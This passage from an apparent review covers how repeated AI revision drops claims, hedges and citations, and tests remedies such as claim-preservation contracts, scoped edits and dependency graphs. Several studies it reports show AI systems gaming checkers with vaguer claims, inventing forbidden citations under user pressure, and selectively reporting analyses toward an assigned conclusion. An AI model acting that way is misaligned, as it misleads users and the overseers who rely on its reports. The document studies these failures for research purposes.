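The checker's own scores would not show any of these losses. Scoring the result with a second model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that if the two judges' errors are correlated, the shared errors will look like improvement. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for patent drafts kept rising as the judge guided the revisions, but its rankings agreed only weakly with a patent attorney's on some qualities.

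An outside measure also has to cover omissions, which are hard for checkers to confirm. *One note in three* (2026) had a panel of checkers verify suspected errors in notes written by medical transcription systems. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. More of the suspected omissions may have been false alarms, but it is also harder to judge whether a note should have mentioned something than to look up a dose.

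### Errors that the loops removed

These loops did damage, but they also removed many serious errors. In Gemma's clinical notes, the number of critical unsupported claims fell from 26 in the first drafts to 6 within five drafts. The checker produced both counts, but ROUGE-L scores, which it did not measure, provide some independent support. With a limit of three drafts, the notes that passed had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.518 against the references, compared with 0.456 for those that failed.

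Feedback from a judge can also improve answers as measured by a different grader. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one revision guided by a judge raised an independent grader's score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* found that its feedback loop made one set of tables worse and left the average quality of another unchanged. Removing the content of the judge's feedback barely changed the decline.

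In the cardiology study, the loop started with 284 false claims that the checker had caught. In the final answers, the checker flagged 49, spread over 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). This is about a sixfold reduction in false claims. Masimov and colleagues describe it as roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare the number of false claims at the start with the number of affected answers at the end. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 errors, far fewer than it removed.

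The 1.7% figure leaves out wrong claims that the checker accepted. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found five wrong. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, with a 95% interval of 95 to 963. The checker may therefore have missed more false claims than it caught. The loop did not cause those errors, but a clean result from the checker does not rule them out.

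Requiring a second checker, GPT-5.4, to agree that a claim was false before rewriting it would have spared 20 of the 44 claims that rewriting made wrong. It would also have left 50 of the 284 false claims uncorrected.

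## Fixing the claims before revising

A checker looks for faults after the model has written a draft. Before revision starts, an author can also write down what the model must not change. Every later draft can then be compared with that fixed standard instead of with the previous draft, which may already have drifted.

*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (Rudkin, 2026) develops this idea for academic papers. The framework applies to any proposed edit, whether from a co-author, a referee or a language model. Rudkin proposes a mechanism but reports no test of whether it improves the revised text.

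### Six constraints in order of priority

Rudkin sorts the properties of a manuscript into three classes. Fixed properties include verified facts, correct calculations, required qualifications and the claims the author has authorised. They change only if the evidence or the argument changes. Contextual constraints come from the setting, such as a discipline's terminology or a journal's format. Presentation choices include sentence structure, paragraph order and transitions, and an editor may change them freely within the limits set by the facts, the argument and the setting.

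Two reasonable requests can still conflict, so Rudkin ranks six controls. The examples from the invented council brief are additions.

| Priority | Control | Example from the council brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified evidence and correct mathematics or statistics | A revenue total matches its source |
| 2 | The claim-preservation contract | The reduced rate stays in the recommendation |
| 3 | Binding requirements from a publisher, editor or referee | The council accepts at most two pages |
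| 4 | The style of the particular outlet | Council briefs open with the recommendation |
| 5 | General writing advice | Cut repetition |
| 6 | House style | Use short headings |

A higher control always overrides a lower one. If an editor instead scored each draft on all six controls and added the scores, a large gain in brevity could make up for a lost qualification. Under Rudkin's order, brevity only decides between versions that both keep the qualification.

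Page limits rank below the contract, so if the brief's ten points won't fit on two pages, the model can't quietly drop one. The author has to choose which point to cut, then amend the contract.

### What the contract contains

A claim-preservation contract is a short record of which claims a text may and may not make, the scope of the evidence, which qualifications must stay, and which terms must remain distinct.

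Rudkin's example is an observational study, in which researchers record who took part in a programme but do not assign people to it at random. The paper can say that exposure to the programme "is associated with" lower non-participation later, but not that exposure "reduces" it. Changing "reduces" to "may reduce" doesn't fix this, because the claim is still causal and the study cannot identify a causal effect.

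The contract also requires a sentence explaining that exposure was not random. An editor might otherwise cut it to save space, since "associated" already avoids a causal claim. Editors also cannot alternate between "exposure" and "participation" for variety, because they are different variables.

A contract lasts for one set of revisions. The author can change it after a new analysis or a change of mind, but doing so changes the argument and not just its presentation. The contract restricts only what the text claims, so a model could rewrite every sentence and still comply.

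### A contract for the council brief

The contract fixes the brief's verdict, which is to support a congestion charge on two conditions: new bus services come first, and low-income residents pay a reduced rate. It then lists the ten points and how strongly the brief may assert each one.

| Point | Claim | Permitted strength |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The charge reduces traffic in the centre | Likely |
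| Revenue | Revenue covers the running costs | Possible |
| Air quality | Air improves near main roads | Possible |
| Bus capacity | Existing buses cannot carry everyone who would stop driving | Certain |
| Low-income residents | The full rate takes a larger share of a low income | Certain |
| Shops | Some shops lose trade | Possible |
| Camera costs | Cameras are the largest set-up cost | Certain |
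| Privacy | Cameras record the number plate of every car that enters | Certain |
| Disabled drivers | The scheme exempts disabled drivers | Recommended |
| Legal powers | Existing law allows the charge | Likely |

Suppose the user asks for a shorter passage on money. The current draft reads: "Cameras would be the largest set-up cost. It is also worth noting that, looking further ahead, revenue from the charge could cover the scheme's running costs."

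One possible edit is "Cameras would be the largest set-up cost, but revenue could cover the running costs." The contract allows this because it keeps both points at the permitted strength and changes only the wording and the sentence break.

Another is "The scheme would pay for itself." This is shorter and easier to read, but it violates the contract by changing "could" to "would" and by extending a claim about running costs to the scheme's whole cost, including the cameras, which it no longer mentions. The contract takes priority over the user's wish for brevity, so the longer sentence stays.

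The contract must set a lower limit on the strength of each claim as well as an upper one. With only an upper limit, a model could weaken every claim and still comply, much as the model in the cardiology study passed its checker with vaguer statements. "The charge might have some effect on traffic" therefore also fails, because it is weaker than the "likely" in the contract.

Matching words can't detect that "pay for itself" means more than "cover the running costs", so someone still has to check the meaning. A contract should make this easier for an LLM judge, which can check one line at a time, as Kaliutau's judges did with their checklist.

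### Experiments with written limits

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) comes closest to testing the idea. Its writing system labels each claim as a fact, an inference, an assumption or a gap to fill, and bars a revision from changing that status without a new classification. A style edit, for example, can't turn an assumption into a fact.

They gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 three carefully hedged paragraphs, along with the data behind them, and asked for versions that were "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number or a superlative, or reduced the number of hedging words. All 45 revisions drifted under an ordinary prompt, compared with 28 of 45 when the prompt included a condensed set of the system's rules.

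Those rates understate the improvement, because a single lost hedge counts as drift. The models removed 151 hedges under the ordinary prompt and 40 with the rules, and the number of superlatives they added fell from 56 to zero. Counting hedging words is a crude measure, though, because a good revision can replace two hedges with one that expresses the same uncertainty. The paragraphs were also synthetic and revised only once, and the models had general rules rather than the list of each paragraph's claims that Rudkin's contract would give them.

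Another of their tests shows that a limit can fail when it exists only in the prompt. The models had to cite only papers from a supplied set and leave a placeholder where none of them supported a topic. A follow-up message said that the editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o-mini filled 26 of 36 gaps with invented or forbidden citations, while GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. An impatient user in round four could undo a contract from round one in the same way, at least with a weaker model.

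In *AEGIX PULSE* (2026), Zhao, Chen and Chen describe a commercial system for social media posts that keeps such a record outside the conversation. Before each revision, the system stores what must stay and what may change. If the user asks to adjust the tone or title, it revises the post directly. If a request would change the audience, topic, core problem, value proposition or goal, it redefines the task in a separate step, which starts only after the user confirms it.

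The experiment tested whether a model revises better when it can see the original task and brand description as well as the post and the user's request. It did not test the record or the separate step. On 48 synthetic tasks, an LLM judge scored how well each revision made the requested change and preserved everything else. The average score rose from 4.46 to 4.75 out of 5 with the extra context, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's four comparisons (p = 0.24).

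Human reviewers scored a subset of 24 tasks and also favoured the extra context, by 0.19 points. This is weak support, because the two original reviewers often disagreed and a third had to settle many of the scores. Both versions scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, but they fixed their analysis plan in advance and reported the results that went against them.

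### Should the conclusion be fixed?

A contract that includes the verdict invites an objection with three premises:

1. Revision should improve a document's conclusions as well as its prose.
2. The conclusion of the first draft may be wrong.
3. A model that has to keep a conclusion will bend the evidence towards it.

If all three are true, fixing the verdict preserves mistakes and makes them look better supported than they are.

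Rudkin accepts the first premise and cites writing research that treats revision as a way to rethink an argument. But some revision requests do not call for rethinking. A user who asks for shorter sentences has not asked for a different conclusion, and may not check whether the conclusion has changed.

The second premise is true, but leaving a wrong verdict open won't necessarily correct it, because models are unreliable at correcting themselves without outside feedback. A style edit might change a right verdict as well as a wrong one.

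The third premise has the most evidence. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and asked them to write a paper supporting each one. They almost never refused. The best agent scored 27.4 out of 100 for resistance, a measure that falls as a paper becomes more polished, persuasive and faithful to the claim. This is an extreme case because the prompt explicitly asked for support.

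A much lighter push also works. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, all the agents had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, then chose one to report.

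The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round and moved apart over the next nine. The agents' final choices widened the gap. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports, and most human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. Someone reading only the final report would therefore have had trouble spotting the selection.

The effect depends on the data, however. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, had a model interpret four sets of results under four instructions. When told to look only for weaknesses in results that showed a genuine effect, the model got the substance wrong in 29 of 30 reports. When the data contained another obvious explanation for the apparent effect, it got the substance wrong in none of the 120 reports written under the four instructions.

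When asked to look for good news in a study too small to settle the question, the model made 30 errors in 30 reports. These were mostly not the expected errors, because the model tended to claim too confidently that there was no effect. Pressure towards a conclusion can therefore distort a report without moving it in the requested direction.

A model may also read evidence with a bias when nobody has told it what to conclude. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical medical data containing a real harmful effect and changed only the name of the exposure. In every run where the exposure was labeled alcohol, GLM-5.2 found that it caused cancer, but the model reached that conclusion in only 12% of runs where the label was COVID-19 vaccination. Clearer guidance on the analysis raised the 12% to 46%.

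GPT-5.6 Sol reached almost the same verdict on these data whatever the label, so a capable model can avoid the problem. But capability alone may not be enough. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that more capable models shifted their estimates further towards the outcome a user seemed to want.

The reply to the objection is that a contract binds only presentation. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues and by Yang, the agents could choose which analyses to run and which to report. A model shortening a paragraph has no such choice, because the evidence is already in the draft. Reconsidering the verdict should be a separate decision by the author that readers and co-authors can see. Rudkin's order supports this reply because it ranks verified evidence above the contract, so the contract does not protect a verdict if somebody notices that it conflicts with the evidence.

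The reply works well for style edits but less well for requests that mix style with substance. A request for a timetable or a stronger section on costs makes the model look for new material, and a fixed verdict could influence what it finds and keeps. For such requests, it would be safer to suspend the verdict while the model gathers evidence and have the model list separately anything that counts against the verdict. The ten points and two conditions can remain as things the new draft must address. No experiment has tested this arrangement.

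### A source withdrawn between drafts

Suppose the brief's claim about traffic rests on two studies of charges in other cities, and a journal retracts one of them after the second draft. The remaining study and the brief's other points may or may not be enough to support the verdict. Keeping the verdict without comment could leave an unsupported recommendation in place, and dropping it the same way could discard a sound one. According to the reply, the retraction should prompt an explicit decision about whether to keep the verdict. If the model makes that decision, it has to work out what the remaining evidence supports.

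Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this ability in ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, a model must choose among three candidates, picking the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answers, the user withdraws the priority and asks again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where the candidate that had priority also has the highest score, and change in the other half.

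The models answered every first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. Based on some of their written explanations, the models seemed to treat a candidate who had lost priority as disqualified and compare only the other two. The equivalent mistake in the brief would be to treat the loss of one favourable study as evidence against the charge.

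The researchers also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal. Brief reasoning means the model wrote a short explanation before answering.

| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Answer should stay, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 |
| Tracking a person's location | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 |
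| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 |

The logic problems may exaggerate the imbalance. When the answer to one of them should change, it always changes to "Unknown", so a model that tended to answer "Unknown" after any withdrawal would do well on those cases and badly on the rest. The models had answered only 63% and 53% of the original logic questions correctly, so not every later error came from the withdrawal.

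Instructions such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported" helped little, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay. Training on a task raised accuracy on that task by 32 to 53 points, but training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points. A sentence in the contract asking the model to reconsider fairly is therefore unlikely to be enough.

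The models had at most 32 billion parameters and chose from short, fixed answers. Stronger models may do much better, and revising a document is a different task. A brief usually gives several reasons for its verdict, which could make the remaining support easier or harder to notice.

In medicine, most conclusions seem to survive the loss of a source, which would make these errors matter more. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, after removing retracted trials. The removals changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

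Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a verdict should change after 16% of withdrawals. At the rates for the candidate task, a model would decide correctly in

0.84 × 46.7% + 0.16 × 93.1% ≈ 54%

of cases, or 77% with brief reasoning. Leaving every verdict alone would be right 84% of the time, though it would also keep every verdict that should have changed. People tend to make that second mistake. Only 5% of the affected reviews corrected themselves after a retraction.

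These figures support keeping the verdict in the draft, marked as under review, until a person decides. For that to work, the contract must list the sources behind each claim, so that a retraction can be traced to the lines it affects. Jha and colleagues' system already links claims to evidence in this way.

A model can help by gathering the remaining evidence. The revision agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) looks for independent evidence on each claim that a report's conclusion depends on. It keeps the supported claims, corrects the contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest. In the council's case, the model should only propose these changes, because changing the traffic claim could decide the verdict.

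Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a similar procedure for human authors. Its framework for updating reviews has them check whether any included study has been retracted and how that affects the review. Its handbook chapter *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2023) also requires authors to report changes clearly to readers.

The council could keep the charge and both conditions but lower the permitted strength of the traffic claim from "likely" to "possible", since one study now supports it instead of two. The next revision would then start from the amended contract, and a model that restored "likely" would break it.

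## Limiting which passages may change

A scoped edit restricts changes to a chosen passage, unlike a contract, which restricts the claims a text may make. The model or the user locates the passage, states the action (insert, delete or modify) and changes only that passage. A program or a person then checks the rest of the new draft against the old one.

In round three of the council brief, for example, the plan could be to modify the air-quality section at the words "may improve air quality near main roads". An ordinary program can check that everything outside that section is unchanged, as it should be, but it can't judge the new sentence.

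The limit can be given to the model as an instruction, but the model can still change any sentence. A program can instead enforce the limit, as in *MOSCOPT* (2026), which describes a system for improving language-model agents. The model proposes additions and deletions, each tied to a short string from the document. The program finds the string, makes the change and logs the edit as applied, skipped or failed.

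### Edit plans and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies for the broken criteria in MR DRE, both based on instructions. They tested these on two of the five agents, using the 75 questions from their longer revision runs.

In the first remedy, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into an edit plan, a list of deletions, insertions and modifications. Each entry named a section, quoted up to 18 words from the report to show where the edit belonged, and described the content needed there without supplying new facts or finished prose. The agent received the plan with instructions to apply only those edits and not to rewrite whole sections.

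In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, revised the report instead of the agent. The model could run up to ten web searches and was told to address the feedback locally without changing other parts.

The table shows the break rate as a percentage and the change in the other scores, in points, from the first draft to the second.

| Agent and feedback | Remedy | Break rate | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
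|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | None | 29.6 | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 |
| OpenAI, content | Edit plan | 16.1 | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 |
| OpenAI, content | Reviser | 10.7 | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 |
| OpenAI, format | None | 19.1 | −4.5 | −19.9 | −12.6 |
| OpenAI, format | Edit plan | 14.5 | −3.7 | −31.7 | −17.3 |
| OpenAI, format | Reviser | 16.8 | −3.1 | −16.3 | −11.9 |
| DR Tulu, content | None | 25.6 | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
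| DR Tulu, content | Edit plan | 14.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| DR Tulu, content | Reviser | 9.5 | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 |
| DR Tulu, format | None | 13.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| DR Tulu, format | Edit plan | 12.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| DR Tulu, format | Reviser | 12.6 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −20.1 |

Under content feedback, the plan nearly halved the break rate and the reviser cut it by almost two thirds. Coverage rose in all four cases, and the agents carried out at least as many requests as before. Noise in the judge's scores could account for much of the 10% break rate that remained with the reviser.

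Results for format feedback improved much less, and coverage still fell in every case. The likely reason is that many format requests don't apply to a single passage. A request for more varied sentence lengths, for example, applies to every paragraph, so a plan that quotes one passage can't limit where the model makes changes.

Citations are the main weakness. Faithfulness fell in seven of the eight cases with a remedy, and in four of them it fell further than without one. When the reviser handled DR Tulu's format feedback, groundedness (the share of claims with a citation) fell from roughly 77% to 49%. This drop is especially odd because faithfulness barely moved and the requests were only about presentation.

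The reviser was also a different model from the agent it replaced, so its lower break rate could come from the model, the instructions or both. Both remedies had a model return the whole report, so the experiment measures the effect of asking for a scoped edit. This is a weaker test than having a program copy the unedited passages, which would have kept every citation in them.

### Small corrections to unsupported claims

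*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, aimed to improve citations without disturbing the rest of the text. A language model checked a passage that another model had written. It listed questions that the passage raised, searched the web for each one and compared the passage with the best evidence. Where the two disagreed, the model identified the words to change, then rewrote the passage with as few changes as possible.

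One worked example in the prompt corrects the claim that a sleeper's nose switches nostrils "about every 45 minutes". The evidence gives about two hours, and the correction changes only the time.

The system rejected any edit that changed more than 50 characters or half the length of the text. The limit is crude, but a program enforces it, so it holds even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

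Gao and colleagues also recognised that support from sources is a poor measure by itself. An editor could achieve perfect support by deleting the passage and pasting in a web page. They therefore combined a count of changed characters with a human judgement of whether the revision kept the author's intent:

preservation = intent × (1 − characters changed ÷ original length)

Intent is 1 if the revision fully preserves the author's intent and 0 otherwise, and the score cannot fall below 0. A correction that changes 10 characters in a 200-character passage and keeps the intent scores 0.95. Adding a "not" that reverses the author's point changes fewer characters but scores 0.

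A later review by Huang shows how much this mattered on factual passages. An earlier trained editor called EFEC raised the share of supported sentences by 12.9 points, compared with 8.0 for RARR using the same retrieved evidence. But EFEC fully preserved the intent in only 16.0% of cases, while RARR preserved it in 90.0%.

RARR changes a claim only when the evidence disagrees with it, so an invented figure could remain if the web search finds nothing about it. The passages it revised were also short. In a long report, correcting one sentence could affect a recommendation ten pages later, and RARR has no step for finding such effects.

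### Training a model to propose separate edits

Training can change a model's tendency to edit too much, while prompts and size limits only counteract it. Ziegenbein and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make online arguments more appropriate, for instance less hostile or easier to follow. *HyperEdit* (2025) has a related aim and concentrates the training signal on the words that should change.

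The trained model doesn't return a new argument. It returns a list of edits, each consisting of a span within a sentence and its replacement, which the author can accept or reject one at a time. An edit counts as human-like if it passes three automatic tests:

- the new sentence is close enough in meaning to the old one, according to an embedding model
- it is no less fluent than before, so the edit works even if the author rejects all the others
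- the pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles the patterns in a large collection of human edits

The reward combines these tests with a score for the whole argument:

reward = α × appropriateness + (1 − α) × (human-like edits ÷ proposed edits)

The weight α sets how much the resulting argument counts relative to the individual edits. Appropriateness is the argument's score after applying only the human-like edits, or 0 if there are none. If α is 0.5, three of four edits are human-like, and the resulting argument scores 0.6, the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675.

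After training, 67% of the model's edits passed all three tests, up from 54%. Its edits made 42% of the arguments appropriate, barely more than the 40% before training. A version rewarded only for appropriateness made 90% of the arguments appropriate, but only 32% of its edits passed all three tests. Making an argument appropriate apparently often takes more than small edits that preserve its meaning.

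Repeating the process for 11 rounds closed some of that gap, raising the share of appropriate arguments by 24 percentage points. Individual edits remained about as likely to pass the similarity test, but the similarity between the original argument and the edited one fell from about 0.74 to about 0.50. Each test compares a sentence only with its previous version, so small, acceptable edits can add up to a large change.

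Three native English speakers rated 200 individual edits on a five-point scale. The trained model's edits scored 4.41 for similarity, against 4.29 for the untrained model and 3.13 for an earlier system that rewrote whole arguments. The improvement over the untrained model was statistically significant only for fluency.

In a second study, three raters compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality. They ranked the version after 11 rounds first 82% of the time and the version after one round first 9% of the time, even though the 11-round version had moved much further from the original argument. Their preference is reasonable if the original was abusive or incoherent, but, as with the Wikipedia rewrites, readers' approval is weak evidence that the meaning survived.

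Separate sentence edits are also poorly suited to restructuring. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that this format may not be able to express reordering claims or moving material between paragraphs. The model can propose deleting a point in one place and inserting it in another, but if the writer accepts the deletion and rejects the insertion, the document loses the point. They found few problems of this kind when they inspected the output by hand, but they tested online arguments, which have much less structure to rearrange than a policy brief.

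### Edits that stay too local

An edit can also change too little. If the council raises the proposed charge and the model updates only the sentence that states it, the brief will contradict itself, because the revenue estimate and the discussion of low incomes will still be based on the old amount.

*HiCaM* (Shi, Luo et al., 2025) illustrates this with a story about Captain Delmar, whose aunt owns the family estate. The requested change gives the captain control of the estate. In the changed story his relationship with his aunt is strained, so he should visit rarely and have little contact with another character, Arabella Mason. The paper's example of a poor revision transfers the estate but leaves the captain's dealings with Mason unchanged.

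Their framework tries to find such passages before any rewriting. A language model lists the people and things that the request affects and describes how each should change. It then builds two aids:

- a summary tree, which divides the text into parts and summarises what each part contains about those people and things
- a causal graph, whose arrows record that one of them causes, depends on or affects another

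The model goes through the tree with the graph as a guide and writes a suggestion for each part that needs a change. It leaves the other parts out of the plan. The final text comes from these suggestions.

Shi and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to rewrite the text directly, on stories, government reports, meeting transcripts and other long documents. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the framework's version in 64% to 69% of comparisons on average, depending on which model did the rewriting. Direct rewrites also shrank relative to the original as the texts got longer, probably because the models summarised parts they should have kept. The framework's win rates were slightly higher among outputs of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the judge's choices.

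Removing the causal graph lowered the average win rate in one set of tests from 68.5% to 57.8%. On one Chinese collection, the rate fell from 79.5% to 50.3%, no better than the direct rewrite. On government reports, it barely changed, from 68.8% to 68.5%. Those reports are the documents most like the council brief, so it is unclear how much the graph would help with the brief. The judge gave only an overall preference, and no one counted how many dependent passages each version missed.

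*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system from Microsoft, combines the search for dependent passages with local editing. It builds a graph of a document's sections, paragraphs, tables and figures, with links for explicit references, such as "Figure 3", and implicit ones, such as a paragraph that relies on an earlier definition. For each edit, the model receives the part being edited, what it relies on and what relies on it, usually 10% to 15% of the document. The system then checks for broken references, changed terms and passages that no longer fit together.

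In the comparison condition, the model read the entire document and changed only the target section. Averaged over six models, the consistency score was 57% with the full document and 76% with the graph. Using the graph also took about 16% fewer tokens per edit. Reading the whole document evidently doesn't ensure that a model notices what else must change. But the score mainly covers structure and cross-references, so the loss of a condition from a recommendation might not be detected.

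### Dependency records and unfinished repairs

How useful a dependency record is depends on whether it is complete. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an incomplete record. They invented six workspaces of four linked projects each and changed the underlying facts twice. After each change, a model had to update the affected items without introducing errors into the others. Fixed rules determined the correct value of every item, so a program could score the result exactly.

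With full-context editing, the model could change any item. With dependency-scoped editing, it could change only items that depended on the altered facts, according to an index a language model had built beforehand. The researchers combined each scope with four ways of revising: the model made one pass, reviewed its own work, received a list of failed items from a checker, or received that list and also carried unresolved failures, called repair obligations, into the next round of changes. They ran each combination 18 times per model.

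| Scope | Revision | DeepSeek Flash, wrong items (%) | DeepSeek Flash, fully correct runs | GLM-5.3-Flash, wrong items (%) | GLM-5.3-Flash, fully correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | One pass | 12.8 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Full context | Self-review | 18.8 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Full context | Checker feedback | 11.4 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Full context | Feedback and obligations | 14.2 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
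| Dependency | One pass | 5.6 | 15 | 2.8 | 15 |
| Dependency | Self-review | 5.6 | 15 | 2.8 | 15 |
| Dependency | Checker feedback | 5.6 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| Dependency | Feedback and obligations | 8.3 | 15 | 0 | 18 |

Limiting which passages could change helped DeepSeek Flash, which tended to damage correct items when it could edit them. Under self-review, its error rate was 13.3 percentage points lower with the limit (95% interval 2.8 to 26.6). GLM made no errors with full access, so the limit could not reduce its errors, and it increased them when there was no checker feedback.

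Under dependency-scoped editing, neither model made an error in the five workspaces with complete indexes. All of the errors came from the sixth, where the index lacked the same four links every time, so the models could not edit two of the twelve items that needed updating. GLM's 2.8% error rate is those two errors in twelve, averaged over the six workspaces. The indexes contained 414 of the 426 required links overall, so a record that is 97% complete can still prevent a necessary repair. Checker feedback solved this for GLM because it could widen the scope to include the failed items.

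Repair obligations had mixed results. With them, GLM finished its repairs in 36 revision calls instead of 39, but DeepSeek did worse. In one failed repair, DeepSeek adjusted a later item to agree with an earlier one that was wrong. The number of failed checks fell from three to two, but the number of wrong items rose from four to six. A similar error in the brief would be recalculating the subsidy for low-income residents from a mistaken revenue total, which would make the two figures agree but leave both wrong.

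Lin and colleagues tested a remedy by replaying the models' proposed revisions under different rules for accepting them. When everything was accepted, 13 of DeepSeek's 130 proposals introduced new errors. A selective rule, which accepted a change only if it and everything it depended on passed their checks, let no new errors through. Rejecting the entire revision after any failed check also prevented new errors but discarded more useful work, improving the workspace in 48 cases, compared with 67 under the selective rule. For GLM, whose proposals introduced no new errors, the selective rule only delayed a few correct updates.

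These experiments had exact rules to check against, which prose lacks. It takes judgement to decide whether a paragraph on shops depends on the size of the charge, and an index for an essay would probably miss more links than one for a set of project records.

### What each method protects and costs

The methods protect different things, and none of the studies measured all four of wording, points, stance and citations.

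| Method | Wording elsewhere | Points | Stance | Citations | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit plan | Protected by instruction only | 12–16% of covered criteria broken | Not measured | Usually got worse | One model call to write the plan |
| Separate reviser | Protected by instruction only | 10–17% broken | Not measured | Usually got worse | A second model and up to ten searches |
| RARR | A program rejects large edits | Not measured separately | Intent kept in 90% of factual passages | Improved | Searches and checks for each question |
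| Trained sentence editor | Changes come as separate edits | Not measured | Similarity tested per edit, but meaning drifted over rounds | Not measured | Training, then review by the author |
| HiCaM | Unaffected parts left out of the plan | Only an overall preference | Not measured | Not measured | Two to three times the computing |
| LEDGER | Only the target and its dependants change | Not measured | Not measured | Internal references checked | Building and updating the graph |
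| Dependency-scoped editing | Items outside the scope locked | Exact check of project items | Not measured | Not measured | Building the index, with total token use slightly higher |

The largest gap in these evaluations is stance. RARR's human ratings of intent come closest to measuring it, but raters give one verdict on a short passage and might not notice a "may" that became a "will". Embedding similarity, which the trained editor relies on, is even less sensitive to such a change.

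A limit on scope also doesn't protect content inside the passage that the user wants changed. In the council brief, an enforced limit would have saved the paragraphs on shops and number-plate privacy, which disappeared while the model was adding a timetable. It would not have saved the reduced rate, a condition the model dropped while writing the new opening the user had asked for, or prevented the invented 18%, which appeared in the paragraph under revision. Guarding against those two errors requires a contract that lists the condition and specifies how strong the air-quality claim may be.

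Some requests cover almost the whole document. If the user wants the brief cut to half its length, any paragraph may change, so the program has very little text to protect. The user then has to split the request into smaller ones, such as a word limit for each section, before a scoped edit can help. This takes more of the user's time, but it also makes the user choose which sections lose the most.
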